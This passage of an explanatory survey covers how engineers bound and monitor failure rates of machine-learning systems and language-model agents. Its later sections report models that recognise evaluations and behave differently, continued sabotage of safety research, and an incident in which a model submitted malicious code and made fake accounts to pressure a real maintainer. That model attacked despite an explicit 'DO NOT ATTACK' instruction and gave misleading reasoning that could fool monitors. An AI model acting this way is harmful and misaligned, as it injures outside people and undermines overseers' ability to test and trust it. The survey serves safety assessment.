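The program had 12 known faults, so Bishop could calculate how its failure rate would change after a switch of inputs. The rate stayed within the rescaled bound in both switches Bishop plotted, and an antenna-design program with 28 known faults gave similar results. But $S$ is an average over the places where a fault might be, so the true increase can exceed $S$ if the faults lie in the rarely tested branch.

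Execution counts, like code coverage, provide little information about a neural network. The counts would hardly change if an aircraft moved from clear skies to haze, so $S$ would stay near 1 while the failure rate rose. Engineers have to count by situation instead.

### Separate estimates for each situation

Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, divide the operational design domain into situations, such as "rain, at night", and keep a separate record of successes and failures for each. With $r$ successes and $s$ failures, the estimated chance of success is

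$$\frac{r+1}{r+s+2},$$

which starts at one half and moves towards the observed rate as data accumulate. If the system is only 80% sure that it is raining, a failure counts as 0.8 of a failure in rain and 0.2 in dry weather. To get an overall figure, the method weights each situation's estimate by how often the situation occurs.

Herd and colleagues applied it to an object detector and a public set of driving images. The detector found 16,101 of 24,650 people, or 65.3%. It found 65.0% in clear daylight and about 58% on rainy nights, but only 5 of 22 in fog at dawn or dusk. Those 22 were fewer than one in a thousand of the people, so they barely affected the overall rate.

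Suppose the share of people the detector encounters in fog at dawn or dusk rose 112-fold, to 10%. Applying the $W$ rule to the pooled miss rate would give a limit far above 100% on the new miss rate. The separate records give a much more useful estimate. The detector found 65.4% of people in all other conditions and an estimated 25% in fog at dawn or dusk, so it should find about 61% in the new mix.

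The method reports a wide spread for the fog estimate, which comes from only 22 cases. Herd and colleagues treat fog as a condition that needs more data rather than as a proven weakness. If the 22 cases were independent, however, the exact binomial calculation would put the detection rate in fog below 42% at 95% confidence, which is clearly worse than in daylight. Several of the people may have appeared in the same picture, which would weaken that conclusion.

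The number of situations is a practical obstacle because it multiplies with every condition that engineers add. According to the Department of Defense, the combinations of conditions and scenarios that an autonomous system might meet could easily number in the billions or trillions. Most would have no data, so their estimates would stay near the starting value of one half. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that the overall figure also leaves out situations that nobody thought to list.

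CUBICS also weights old and new evidence equally, so its estimates, like Waymo's cumulative crash figures, change slowly when performance gets worse. Detecting a decline quickly requires a different kind of calculation.

### Monitoring that allows for constant checking

An engineer could test every week, at the 5% level, whether the failure rate has risen above its limit. If the system is exactly at the limit and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is up to $1-0.95^{52}$, or 93%. Engineers who test repeatedly need a method that keeps the overall chance of a false alarm below a chosen level, however often they test.

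In one such test, the engineer starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets that the failure probability exceeds the limit, at odds that would be fair if the probability equaled the limit. With a limit of 0.001, each failure might multiply the stake by 5 and each success by 0.995/0.999, or about 0.996. On average, the stake then stays the same if the failure probability is exactly 0.001 and shrinks if it is lower.

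By Ville's inequality, a bettor in a fair or unfavourable game has at most probability $a$ of ever multiplying the stake by $1/a$. Engineers who permit a 5% chance of a false alarm therefore raise the alarm when the stake reaches 20 times its starting value. That 5% limit covers all their checks together, even if they check after every use indefinitely.

In this example, two failures in the first 57 uses would raise the alarm, as would three in the first 459. If the failure probability jumped to 0.01 at the start, the alarm would come after roughly 250 uses on average. Detection is slower if the change comes late, because a long run of successes shrinks the stake. After 3,000 successes, about six millionths of the stake is left, and the same jump would take about 1,240 uses to detect.

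Engineers can limit this loss by holding back part of the stake for later bets. They might start a new bet each month, with half of the stake in the first month, a sixth in the second, a twelfth in the third, and so on, so that the shares never add up to more than the whole stake. The twelfth month's bet starts with 1/156 of the stake and would detect the jump after about 660 uses.

The same method can tighten a bound. To show that the failure probability is below 0.001, the engineer bets against the hypothesis that it is 0.001 or higher. If each success multiplies the stake by 1/0.999 and any failure wipes it out, the stake reaches 20 after about 3,000 successes. This is the ordinary zero-failure rule, so engineers following it may check the results as often as they like. If a failure instead multiplies the stake by 0.2, the bet needs about 3,700 successes with no failures and 5,800 with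 one. A fixed test plan that tolerates one failure needs only 4,700 trials, but engineers must choose its length in advance.

*Tracking the Risk of a Deployed Model and Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) describes a monitor of this kind. It calculates a lower limit, valid at every moment, on the error rate in service. It raises an alarm when this limit exceeds an upper limit on the original error rate plus a tolerance that engineers choose. A change in the inputs that leaves the model about as accurate as before therefore rarely raises an alarm, whereas a detector that monitors only the inputs might react to every change of season.

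Later work extends the idea to models that adapt. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) adjusts to mild changes in the inputs and raises an alarm for more severe ones. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) covers models that update themselves on incoming data without access to the correct answers.

### When correct answers arrive late or never

To settle each bet, engineers must know whether the system was right. Sometimes they find out within seconds. As Salako and Muhammad point out, engineers can check a model's predictions of where nearby cars will go against where the cars went. In other cases, people have to work it out later. In a large US field trial of vehicle warning systems, equipment recorded video, along with sensor data ten times a second, and analysts later sorted the results into valid, false and missed alerts.

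The betting test remains valid when answers are delayed if engineers settle the bets in their original order, but the alarm comes later. If answers take 30 days and a fleet makes 100 approaches a day, it will make 3,000 approaches before the first answer arrives. At a failure probability of 0.01, about 30 of them would be failures. Settling each bet as its answer arrives is quicker, but it can cause false alarms if people report failures sooner than they confirm successes.

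If checking every use is impractical, engineers can check a random sample. If they checked 5% of uses, the alarm that needed about 250 checked answers would come after about 5,000 uses, by which time the system would have failed about 50 times. The sample must be random because engineers who checked only suspicious-looking cases would overestimate the failure rate and might never see the failures that looked normal.

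Sometimes engineers never learn whether a system's output was correct. If a monitor brakes, for example, they can't observe whether the vehicle would otherwise have crashed, so they have to rely on simulation. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) replaces the missing answers with the output of a second model, trained to predict the first model's errors. This can work if the second model remains accurate, but a change that makes the first model less accurate may also affect the second.

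### Carrying evidence across an update

A bound established for one version of the system may not hold for the next, since every weight in the network may have changed even if conditions have not. If a certified gate and fallback enforce the bound, engineers can replace the learned component without making a new argument for the bound. Otherwise, they need a way to relate the new version's failures to those of the old one.

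The most direct way is to run both versions on the same recorded inputs. The new version can fail only where the old one also failed or where the old one was right, so

$$\text{new failure probability} \le \text{old failure probability} + \text{chance of a new error},$$

where a new error is a case that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. Engineers don't need correct answers for the whole recording, because a new error can occur only where the two versions disagree. Suppose the old runway network has a limit of 0.001. Engineers replay 30,000 independent approaches, the two versions disagree on 30, and the new one is right each time. The chance of a new error is then at most 0.0001 and the new version's limit is 0.0011. Each figure has 95% confidence, so both hold with at least 90% confidence.

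This way, evidence from before the change still counts, provided the recording matches current use. The method suits a network that only identifies what is in the images, but not one that steers, because different steering would have led to different images. For a steering network, engineers would have to simulate the new version's path or test it on the road again.

A change of hardware also creates a new system. In *Pairing Bayesian Methods and Systems Theory to Enable Test and Evaluation*, Wach, Krometis and colleagues (2022) propose a way to carry confidence from a prototype to the final product. They ran the same image recogniser with two drones side by side above the same street, a cheaper one with a 5-megapixel camera and a better one with a 21-megapixel camera. They write that the cheaper drone's results indicate success for the better one, but they give no detection rates, so the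 experiment doesn't show how much confidence should carry over.

### Why "thought to be better" is not enough

Engineers usually release a new version because they think it is better than the last. The argument that a bound on the old version also holds for the new one can be no stronger than that belief. If an assessor is 95% sure that the old version meets a limit and 90% sure that the new one is no worse, their confidence that the new one meets the limit could be as low as 85%.

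Even an assessor who is certain that the new version is better isn't justified in using their belief about the old version as the prior when testing the new one. *On Reliability Assessment when a Software-based System Is Replaced…* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) shows that doing so can lead to an overly optimistic conclusion.

Suppose the assessor is 90% sure that the old version's failure probability is 0.0001 and gives a 10% chance that it is 0.01. The new version is known to be no worse and completes 300 uses without a failure. If the assessor treats it as if it were the old version, Bayes' theorem raises the confidence that its failure probability is at most 0.0001 to 99.4%, because a system that fails once in 100 uses would probably have failed by then. But the improvement might have reduced a failure probability of 0.01 to 0.0002, which still exceeds the limit and gives the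 system a 94% chance of passing the test. In that case, the confidence rises only from 90% to 90.3%.

The improvement has made a bad system harder to detect. A sound argument therefore needs assumptions about how much better the new version is and where. Salako and Muhammad cite two recent extensions of conservative Bayesian inference intended to support such an argument. One treats safe operation before a change as evidence of safety afterwards, under stated assumptions about the improvement. The other adds a belief that the software has no faults, which helps when the new version has little operating history.

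### Changes that a regulator approves in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets medical device manufacturers settle some of these questions before making a change. In December 2022 Congress gave the agency explicit authority to approve a predetermined change control plan as part of an application to market a device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without a new application.

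The FDA finalised its guidance on predetermined change control plans for AI software in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. A plan has three parts. The first describes the specific modifications the manufacturer intends to make. The second, the modification protocol, sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it against acceptance criteria and release the update. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the modifications. The device must keep its intended use, and a modification that fails its tests must not be released.

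An early example is Caption Guidance, software that helps people without specialist training take ultrasound pictures of the heart. The FDA authorised it in February 2020 with a change control plan. In the main study, eight nurses with no ultrasound experience scanned 240 patients, and cardiologists judged 237 of the scans good enough to assess the size of the left ventricle. Treating the patients as independent gives an upper limit of about 3.2% on the rate of inadequate scans, at 95% confidence.

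That figure applies only to the tested version. A plan doesn't extend it to the next version, but it can require that version to pass an equally demanding test, so the manufacturer can't choose a more lenient one after seeing how the update performs. The chance of stating at least one false limit still grows with each version tested. If a manufacturer tests ten successive versions on fresh patients and states a 95% limit for each, that chance could be as high as 40%.

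### Staged licences and learning in service

A change control plan covers changes to the system. Tate and colleagues at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a US research centre, proposed staged licences that mainly cover changes in where and how the system operates. A licence can specify the weather, the terrain and how closely a person supervises the system. A drone might first get a licence for remote control and later one for more independent flight.

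Every update then requires renewing the licence as well as making the change. Tate and colleagues warn that a design change can undermine the arguments behind several licences at once. They would limit the repeated work by building reusable tests around a "normative oracle", a program or person that scores the system's behaviour against a written standard.

On the Boeing 787, for example, developers took a test for misaligned packets of transponder data and built it into the software that handled the packets. They set no standard for the new software and did not monitor its performance in testing, so they did not know how often packets were misaligned or how long the system took to recover.

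The Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook describes much the same approach, which it calls task-based certification. A system gains permission for one task at a time, as a human trainee does, and testing continues after the military accepts it. The later testing combines monitoring in service with realistic exercises and "red teams" that try to make the system fail. The guidebook lists methods but gives no rule for how much new evidence a given change requires.

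The guidebook describes test results for systems that learn in service as "only a snapshot". In one example, a vehicle gets stuck on fallen branches and learns to avoid brown surfaces. Testers might hardly notice the change until the vehicle had to cross brown ground. A system can also forget how to handle rare but important situations, because everyday operation keeps retraining it on common ones.

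The betting test can monitor a system that changes, because Ville's inequality requires only that the chance of failure on each use, given everything that has happened so far, is within the limit. An alarm is therefore good evidence that the system has exceeded its limit at some point. The absence of an alarm is weaker evidence that the system will stay within the limit, because the next version could be worse.

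### Self-improving systems

If a system keeps proposing changes to itself, it needs a gate to accept or reject each one. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, argues that gates based on classification are subject to a severe limit that gates based on proof can avoid.

Let $\delta_n$ be the chance that the gate accepts the $n$th proposal if it is unsafe, and $t_n$ the chance that it accepts the proposal if it is safe. Scrivens wants the sum of all the $\delta_n$ to be finite, so that the total risk stays bounded, and the sum of all the $t_n$ to be infinite, so that improvement never stops. A classifier looks at some features of each proposal, and safe and unsafe proposals can have similar features. A stricter gate therefore rejects more safe proposals too. Scrivens shows that

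$$t_n \le C\,\delta_n^{\beta},$$

where $C$ and $\beta$ depend on how much the two groups overlap and $\beta$ is less than 1. If $\delta_n$ shrinks like $1/n^p$ for some $p$ above 1, and the overlap is large enough, the sum of the $t_n$ is finite and improvement eventually stops.

The sum of the $t_n$ is also limited for any finite number of proposals. Suppose the features follow bell curves whose centres are one standard deviation apart, and the $\delta_n$ may add up to at most 1 over a million proposals. The $t_n$ then add up to at most 87, whereas a gate that accepted half of all safe proposals would reach 500,000.

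The ceiling follows from standard mathematics if the gate gets the same quality of evidence about every proposal, but engineers can test later proposals for longer. Suppose "unsafe" means a failure probability above 0.001, and the gate requires enough failure-free tests to keep $\delta_n$ at $0.05/(n(n+1))$. The $\delta_n$ then add up to at most 0.05. The first proposal needs about 3,700 tests, the hundredth about 12,200 and the millionth about 30,600. If good proposals fail only once in 100,000 uses, even the millionth has a 74% chance of passing. The $t_n$ add up to more than 700,000 over the first million proposals, at a twentieth of the risk that Scrivens allowed.

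More tests separate safe from unsafe proposals more clearly, so the overlap the theorem depends on shrinks. However, Scrivens assumes that the gate uses far fewer resources than a full safety check, which may not be true of long tests. For a limit of one failure in a billion hours, such tests would be infeasible. The theorem is a sound warning against using one fixed, lightweight evaluation forever, but it doesn't show that testing in general must fail.

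Scrivens's escape is to prove that a whole region of settings is safe. Take a controller that keeps a distance $m$ from every obstacle in a list of scenarios. If changing its parameters by one unit can move its path by at most $L$, every controller within

$$r = \frac{m}{L}$$

of the original is safe in those scenarios. The gate accepts any proposal inside this ball and never accepts an unsafe one.

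This contrast between classifiers and proofs is less sharp than Scrivens presents it. The impossibility proof assumes that any region containing some safe proposals also contains some unsafe ones. The verified ball contains only safe proposals, so the assumption fails if such a ball exists. A classifier that used the distance from the original controller as its feature would make the same decisions as the proof-based gate. The important difference between gates is whether they have information that separates safe from unsafe proposals. Scrivens partly concedes this by listing cases where the results don't apply, including updates restricted to a region that engineers have already verified.

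The balls are also very small for language models. Scrivens calculates that they would cover about 12 steps of fine-tuning for a toy model, 3.5 for GPT-2 and 2.3 for a model with 7 billion weights. Even these figures seem too high, because the published radii match a formula that omits how much later layers can amplify a change, a factor that Scrivens's own derivation includes.

In an experiment with GPT-2, all 50 random changes inside a much larger ball were safe, but Scrivens had estimated $L$ from samples instead of proving it. Even with 50 successes, up to about 6% of random changes could still be unsafe, and training doesn't move in random directions. "Safe" meant that the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stayed below twice its original value, so a model that counted as safe could still give dangerous advice.

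A gate with a fixed ball can accept proposals forever, but all of them lie within a few training steps of the original system. Scrivens counts acceptances, and a system could accumulate half a million without improving much. To go further, engineers would have to verify a new ball around an improved version, with a new safety margin and proof each time.

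## Whether the method carries over to language-model agents

A language-model agent pursues a goal in steps, using tools such as a web browser, a command line or an email account. Developers can freeze its weights and count its failures on test tasks. The arithmetic for the runway network therefore applies to it too, but the conditions it depends on are much harder to meet.

Regulators can approve a runway camera for certain weather and certain airports. Nobody can set similar limits for an agent that repairs code and answers legal questions, and users keep finding new tasks for it after release. An agent also has no full specification of the right reply to every request. Careful reviewers can disagree about whether a reply was harmful, so even the count of failures depends on judgement.

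A limit based on ordinary users does not cover users who look for failures. Haze occurs regardless of which runways a network misses, but a person who wants instructions for making a poison can reword the request until one version works. If each attempt has an independent one in 1,000 chance of success, 1,000 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success.

Scale of use is another difficulty. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. Passing a thousand tests without a failure bounds the failure probability at about 0.3%, which would still allow three million failures in a billion queries.

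Testing what a model writes is also a poor substitute for testing what an agent does. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark of sixteen popular agents, none of which had a safety score above 60%. The agents scored 68.4% for the safety of their content but only 30.4% for the safety of their behaviour.

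### Estimating failures too rare to appear in a test

The zero-failure rule treats each test as a pass or a fail. Testing a language model can provide more information, because the model samples its output at random and developers can calculate or estimate the chance of a given output. For example, a query that produced a safe answer may have had a one-in-10,000 chance of producing a dangerous one.

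Wu and Hilton used this information in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024). They estimated how often a small model's first choice would be a particular rare token, for prompts from a known distribution. Their more accurate method, importance sampling, draws extra prompts of the kind that produce the rare token and gives each a smaller weight to compensate.

Suppose a model fails only on prompts that contain a certain phrase, which appears in one prompt in a million. Developers draw 1,000 prompts so that half contain the phrase, and the model fails on 50 of them. Each failure gets a weight of two millionths, so the estimated failure probability is one in ten million. Ordinary sampling would need tens of millions of prompts to see a few failures. But developers have to find the phrase first, and if they miss another phrase that causes failures, the estimate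 will probably be too low.

Jones and colleagues forecast broader kinds of behaviour, such as giving useful instructions for making a dangerous chemical. Their method doesn't require a search for the worst prompts. It extrapolates from the riskiest queries in an ordinary test set:

1. Draw $m$ test queries from the distribution expected in use. For each one, estimate the elicitation probability $p$, the chance that a single answer shows the behaviour.

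2. Convert each probability into a score, which rises as $p$ rises:

$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p).$$

3. Take the ten highest scores. About $i$ in every $m$ queries should score at least as high as the $i$th highest, so fit a straight line through the ten points:

$$\ln\frac{i}{m} = a\psi + b.$$

4. Extend the line to the score that only one query in $n$ would reach, where $n$ is the number of queries expected in use, and convert it back into a probability:

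$$\psi_n = -\frac{\ln n + b}{a}, \qquad p_n = e^{-e^{-\psi_n}}.$$

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, in which the highest values in a sample follow one of three standard patterns under fairly general conditions. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern, for which the line in step 3 is approximately straight at high scores. Each time $n$ grows tenfold, $-\ln p_n$ then shrinks by a constant factor.

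In an invented example with 1,000 test queries, the tenth-riskiest has an elicitation probability of one in a million and the riskiest has one in 10,000. The values of $-\ln p$ are 13.8 and 9.2, so the factor is two thirds. Extending the line gives 6.1 for the riskiest of 10,000 queries and 4.1 for the riskiest of 100,000. The last figure corresponds to a probability of 1.7%, so 100 repeats of that query would be fairly likely to produce a dangerous answer, although none appeared in the test.

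### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on several Claude models, using requests for instructions about 10 chemical and 9 biological substances. They also generated 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that a business gives a model, and looked for ones that made the model choose to seek power, preserve itself or copy itself elsewhere. The method fits a line to the ten highest scores among the test queries. For comparison, they also fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

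The table converts their average errors, which they measured on a logarithmic scale, into the factor by which a typical forecast was wrong.

| Forecast | Error from the ten highest scores | Error from the bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability, dangerous substances | 50-fold | 250-fold |
| Chance of at least one dangerous answer, from 1,000 tests | 20-fold | 320-fold |
| Share of queries that often elicit the behaviour, from 1,000 tests | 6-fold | 11,000-fold |
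| Share of system prompts that induce a misaligned choice | 11-fold | 13,000-fold |

For the highest elicitation probability, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, that share rose to 86%. A developer can therefore learn much more from a clean test with this method than by counting passes. The method could help a developer decide which behaviour to fix first, since a rough estimate is enough for that.

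A safety limit with 95% confidence may be too low at most 5% of the time, but these forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were too low 34% of the time. Jones and colleagues list uncertainty estimates among the improvements still to make. Their experiments only covered deployments up to 1,000 times larger than the test. They expect the line to continue to billions of queries, but checking this would have been too expensive.

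They assume that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution, and suggest building test sets from past usage or a small trial release. They acknowledge that adversaries may adapt to the model and that users may apply it in new settings. Even without such changes, many small risks can add up. If 100,000 queries each have an elicitation probability of one in 100,000, the chance of at least one failure is 63%.

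Bensalem and colleagues describe a later method that estimates a lower limit on how many answers one could sample before the first unsafe one. It does not assume a particular shape for the tail, so it avoids the most doubtful step in the Gumbel method. It still needs new prompts to resemble the ones used for calibration, and Bensalem and colleagues note that nobody has extended it to agents whose safety depends on several layers of checks.

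Developers can test a forecast after release by comparing it with what happens. If they predict one failure in 100,000 conversations, they should find about 100 in ten million. A count of 300 would refute the forecast, while a count of zero might only mean that the people or programs checking the conversations missed the failures.

### Models that recognise a test

All these estimates assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as in use. A model that detects a test may behave differently, even if the test has exactly the same mix of tasks as real use.

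Suppose the model recognises a share $r$ of tests and never fails those. If it fails with probability $f$ whenever it takes the situation for real, and recognition has nothing to do with how hard the task is, testers will measure a failure rate of $(1-r)f$. The failure probability in use could therefore be as high as

$$f = \frac{\text{measured failure rate}}{1-r}.$$

This is the rule for rescaling to a new mix of situations, in which unrecognised tasks are $1/(1-r)$ times as common. A limit of 0.001 from 3,000 clean tests rises to 0.002 if the model recognises half the tests, and to 0.1 if it recognises 99%. If it recognises all of them, the tests support no limit.

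Nobody can measure $r$ directly. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and researchers count how often this text mentions a test, but a model might recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic acknowledges that its checks cannot confidently rule out subtler forms of test awareness, and that a simulated deployment is never a perfect copy of a real one.

Whether a model recognises tests also matters when comparing versions. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests, which look for conduct the developers didn't intend. But in the system card, the safety report published with the model, OpenAI reported more signs that GPT-6.2 Astra knew it was being evaluated. If the share of recognised tests had risen from 50% to 80% (invented figures), the same clean record would support a limit 2.5 times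 as loose.

Testers can make it harder for a model to recognise a test. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built test sessions that models could not reliably tell from records of real deployment. This is good evidence that realistic tests are possible, but it applies only to the models and the kind of task they tried. A later model might notice differences that these models missed.

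In April 2026, AISI found no spontaneous sabotage of safety research by two Anthropic models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7. It then ran continuation tests, which measure whether a model carries on with sabotage already under way. Mythos Preview actively continued it 7% of the time, while Opus 4.7 never did. AISI advises caution about these results because models are becoming more aware of evaluations and the tests cover few kinds of misbehaviour.

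### The July 2026 incident

An incident during AISI's cybersecurity tests provided rare evidence of what models do when the targets are real. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 test runs. In 10 of them, models took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against people or organisations outside the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions. In the most severe case, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept the code (AISI, 2026). The attempt caused no real-world harm.

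Mythos 5 had described the people it was attacking as simulated. If that mistaken belief caused the attack, a model that knows its targets are real might behave much better, and simulated tests would overstate the danger. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation by replaying the incident in a simulation.

On long tasks, a model periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and inserted up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person or that the model was on the real internet. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns while another program simulated replies from the outside world. Separately, they asked the model whether an attack would cause harm and whether the task permitted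 it.

After about four additions on average, Mythos 5 more often than not answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16 additions, it still attacked in every replay. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 replays. If the replays are treated as independent, the upper limit on that rate at 95% confidence is about 28%, so the results support only a loose limit even with the explicit instruction.

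Six of the seven models in this comparison often attacked in situations where, when asked, they answered that an attack would harm real people. This gap between answers and behavior depended partly on the wording of the question, and it was clear in only three models when the researchers asked just whether the maintainer was real. Still, an assessor cannot rule out an action because the model says it would be harmful.

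The models' written reasoning was also an unreliable guide. Only 11% to 57% of the attacking runs, depending on the model, contained explicit reasoning about harm. Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI program because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, but human programmers who use these assistants keep such files too. A monitor that accepted this reasoning might let the attack pass.

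### Inferring real behaviour from simulated tests

The replays support taking misbehaviour in simulations seriously. Mythos 5 attacked just as often after receiving evidence that the target was real, so its statements about simulation look more like a justification for the attacks than their cause. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating undesired behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions that the situation is simulated. They add that some models say they are in a simulation even in deployment.

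The replays were themselves simulated, however, and a model may have guessed that. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of this part of the study because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results. Anthropic's newer Opus 5.5 did not attack, but the researchers think part of the improvement may come from the model being more aware that it might be under test. Passing the test is therefore weaker evidence about such a model than failing it.

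Anthropic faced the same problem when it analysed four other incidents in September 2026. Its models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Newer models did harm less often in a simulated replica, but only after stating that it was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about assuming they would behave as well in reality.

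Simulated tests did at least show signs of the same hazard before another model's release. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks more often than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. The institute ran these tests without the filters that normally block such activity. The comparison helps rank models under those conditions, but it cannot give a failure rate for the released product.

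The rate also depends heavily on where in a run testers start counting. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Anthropic replayed the July incident from one point in the transcript, and Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. The chance of an attack in a whole run would be 83% multiplied by the chance of reaching that point, which the replays don't measure.

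At the other extreme, Anthropic searched transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. The review found the same four incidents and no others as severe, a rate of fewer than one in two million. All four came from evaluations built by one partner, where a configuration mistake had given the model access to real targets, so the low rate may mostly reflect how rarely a model had the opportunity to do such harm. An assessor needs to know both how often the opportunity arises in use and how often the model fails when it does.

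### Monitoring real use

Evidence from real use removes the need to simulate that use, but people can check only a small part of what an agent does. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, describe prediction-powered risk monitoring, which combines many labels from a program with a few from people. Suppose the program marks 0.2% of 100,000 conversations as failures. Reviewers check a random 5,000 of them and find a failure rate 0.1 percentage points higher than the program found in the same 5,000. Adding that difference to the program's 0.2% gives a corrected estimate of 0.3% for the whole set.

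This correction works even if the program makes systematic errors, as long as the reviewers judge correctly and choose their sample at random. If failures are very rare, a sample of 5,000 may contain none, which makes the correction very uncertain. The method turns the estimates into a lower limit on the running failure rate that is valid at every moment, so, like the betting test, it can raise an alarm with a controlled chance of error.

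Banerjee and Raju propose CENTRY, which also estimates where the risk comes from. It compares an AI system's predicted interactions with its observed ones and uses the differences to update estimates of hidden risks in the data, hardware and model. It can then change how the system uses each of them. Banerjee and Raju prove several guarantees under stated assumptions, but acknowledge that behaviour alone may not be enough to determine how much each part contributes to the risk. If its model of the hidden risks is wrong, CENTRY could therefore attribute risk to the wrong part and restrict its use.

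### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a three-part framework that would rely less on test records. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification in the world model, or that the probability of a violation is below a stated limit.

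The closed-loop proofs for aircraft collision avoidance have the same structure. The equations of flight are the world model, and the specification is that the aircraft stays out of the collision zone. Extending this to an agent is hard because the agent's effects may depend on how people respond to an email or how a stranger's software handles a command.

Andrew Dickson objected in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof about a model of the world is not a proof about the world. As with the reactor software, in the worst case almost all of the doubt about the model must be added to the stated limit. If a proof limits the probability of harm to one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the world model is wrong in a way that matters, the overall probability of harm could be just over 1%, and proving a lower limit would hardly reduce it.

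Advocates can reply that a world model doesn't have to predict everything. It can be deliberately pessimistic, assign probabilities to several possibilities and describe only what matters to the specification. Engineers already use such models for braking vehicles and aircraft. This reply is strong for a controller with known physics and a narrow task, but much weaker for a general assistant, because nobody has a reliable pessimistic model of everything people might do with the assistant's answers.

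Specifying harm is as difficult as modelling the world, because nobody can write a rule such as "do not manipulate the user" as a formula. Recent work has therefore mostly enforced rules that people can state exactly. According to Bensalem and colleagues, Agent-C uses logic to encode rules about the order of an agent's actions, and it achieved perfect compliance on retail and airline benchmarks. VeriGuard verifies an agent's policy in advance and monitors it in operation, which reduced the success rate of attacks to nearly zero. These results show that exact guarantees can work for written rules, but such guarantees do not cover harms that the rules leave out.

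### A Bayesian limit on harm

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues addressed uncertainty about the world model in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024). Their guardrail uses many theories of how the world works. Each theory assigns a probability to every possible observation and to harm from any action the agent proposes. The guardrail starts with a prior probability for each theory and updates it by Bayes' theorem as observations arrive.

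The true theory is unknown, but a limit on harm needs only a guarantee that the guardrail will not discard it. If the true theory generates the data, the reciprocal of the guardrail's belief in it behaves like the stake in a fair game, because its expected value after the next observation equals its present value. Ville's inequality then applies. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{belief in the true theory} \ge \delta \times \text{prior belief in it}$$

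at every moment, however long the agent operates. The guardrail can therefore consider every theory whose belief is at or above this level and block an action if any of them predicts too high a chance of harm. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true chance of harm from every permitted action stays within the limit.

The observations do not have to be independent, which matters for an agent whose actions change what it sees next. Bengio and colleagues also prove that, with enough independent observations, the theory with the highest product of belief and predicted harm is at least as pessimistic about an action as the true theory. They don't give a fixed number of observations that is enough.

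Suppose the true theory has a prior probability of one in 1,000 and $\delta$ is 0.05. The guardrail must then consider every theory with a probability of at least one in 20,000. If one of them predicts that opening a particular file will cause disaster, the guardrail blocks the action, even if all the others predict no harm. As observations contradict that theory, its probability may fall below the threshold, and the guardrail can then allow the action.

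The guarantee requires that the true theory be on the list and that the designers can put a lower bound on the prior belief in it. Describing the world realistically would take a very large list, so the prior belief in any one theory would be tiny. For a theory that takes 100 bits to describe, a natural prior is $2^{-100}$, and the threshold becomes about $4 \times 10^{-32}$. The bound would have to account for almost any alarming theory until the data were overwhelmingly against it.

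An alarming theory may agree with the true one about everything observed so far but predict disaster the first time the agent takes a certain new action. No observation before that action can distinguish the two, so only the prior can give the alarming theory less weight. The designers' prior therefore determines how cautious the guardrail is about new actions, much as it determines the strongest claims in conservative Bayesian inference.

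Exact Bayesian updating over a rich set of theories is also infeasible, and a learned approximation has errors. An agent might exploit these by proposing actions whose danger the approximation underestimates. Bengio and colleagues present the work as theory and list turning it into a practical guardrail as an open problem. In 2025, Bengio proposed training a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts without pursuing goals. One purpose would be to estimate harm for such a guardrail, but the errors in those estimates would still need to be bounded.

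### Layered guarantees for agents

Bensalem and colleagues propose dividing the safety claim among three checks, each made once the information required for it is available. Their example is a care robot controlled by a language model. A caregiver asks it to visit rooms 12, 15 and 18 before 15:00, bring water if needed and avoid disturbing residents during rest periods.

- **The user layer** checks the plan before the robot looks at its surroundings. It rejects a plan that leaves out the water or enters a room during rest hours.
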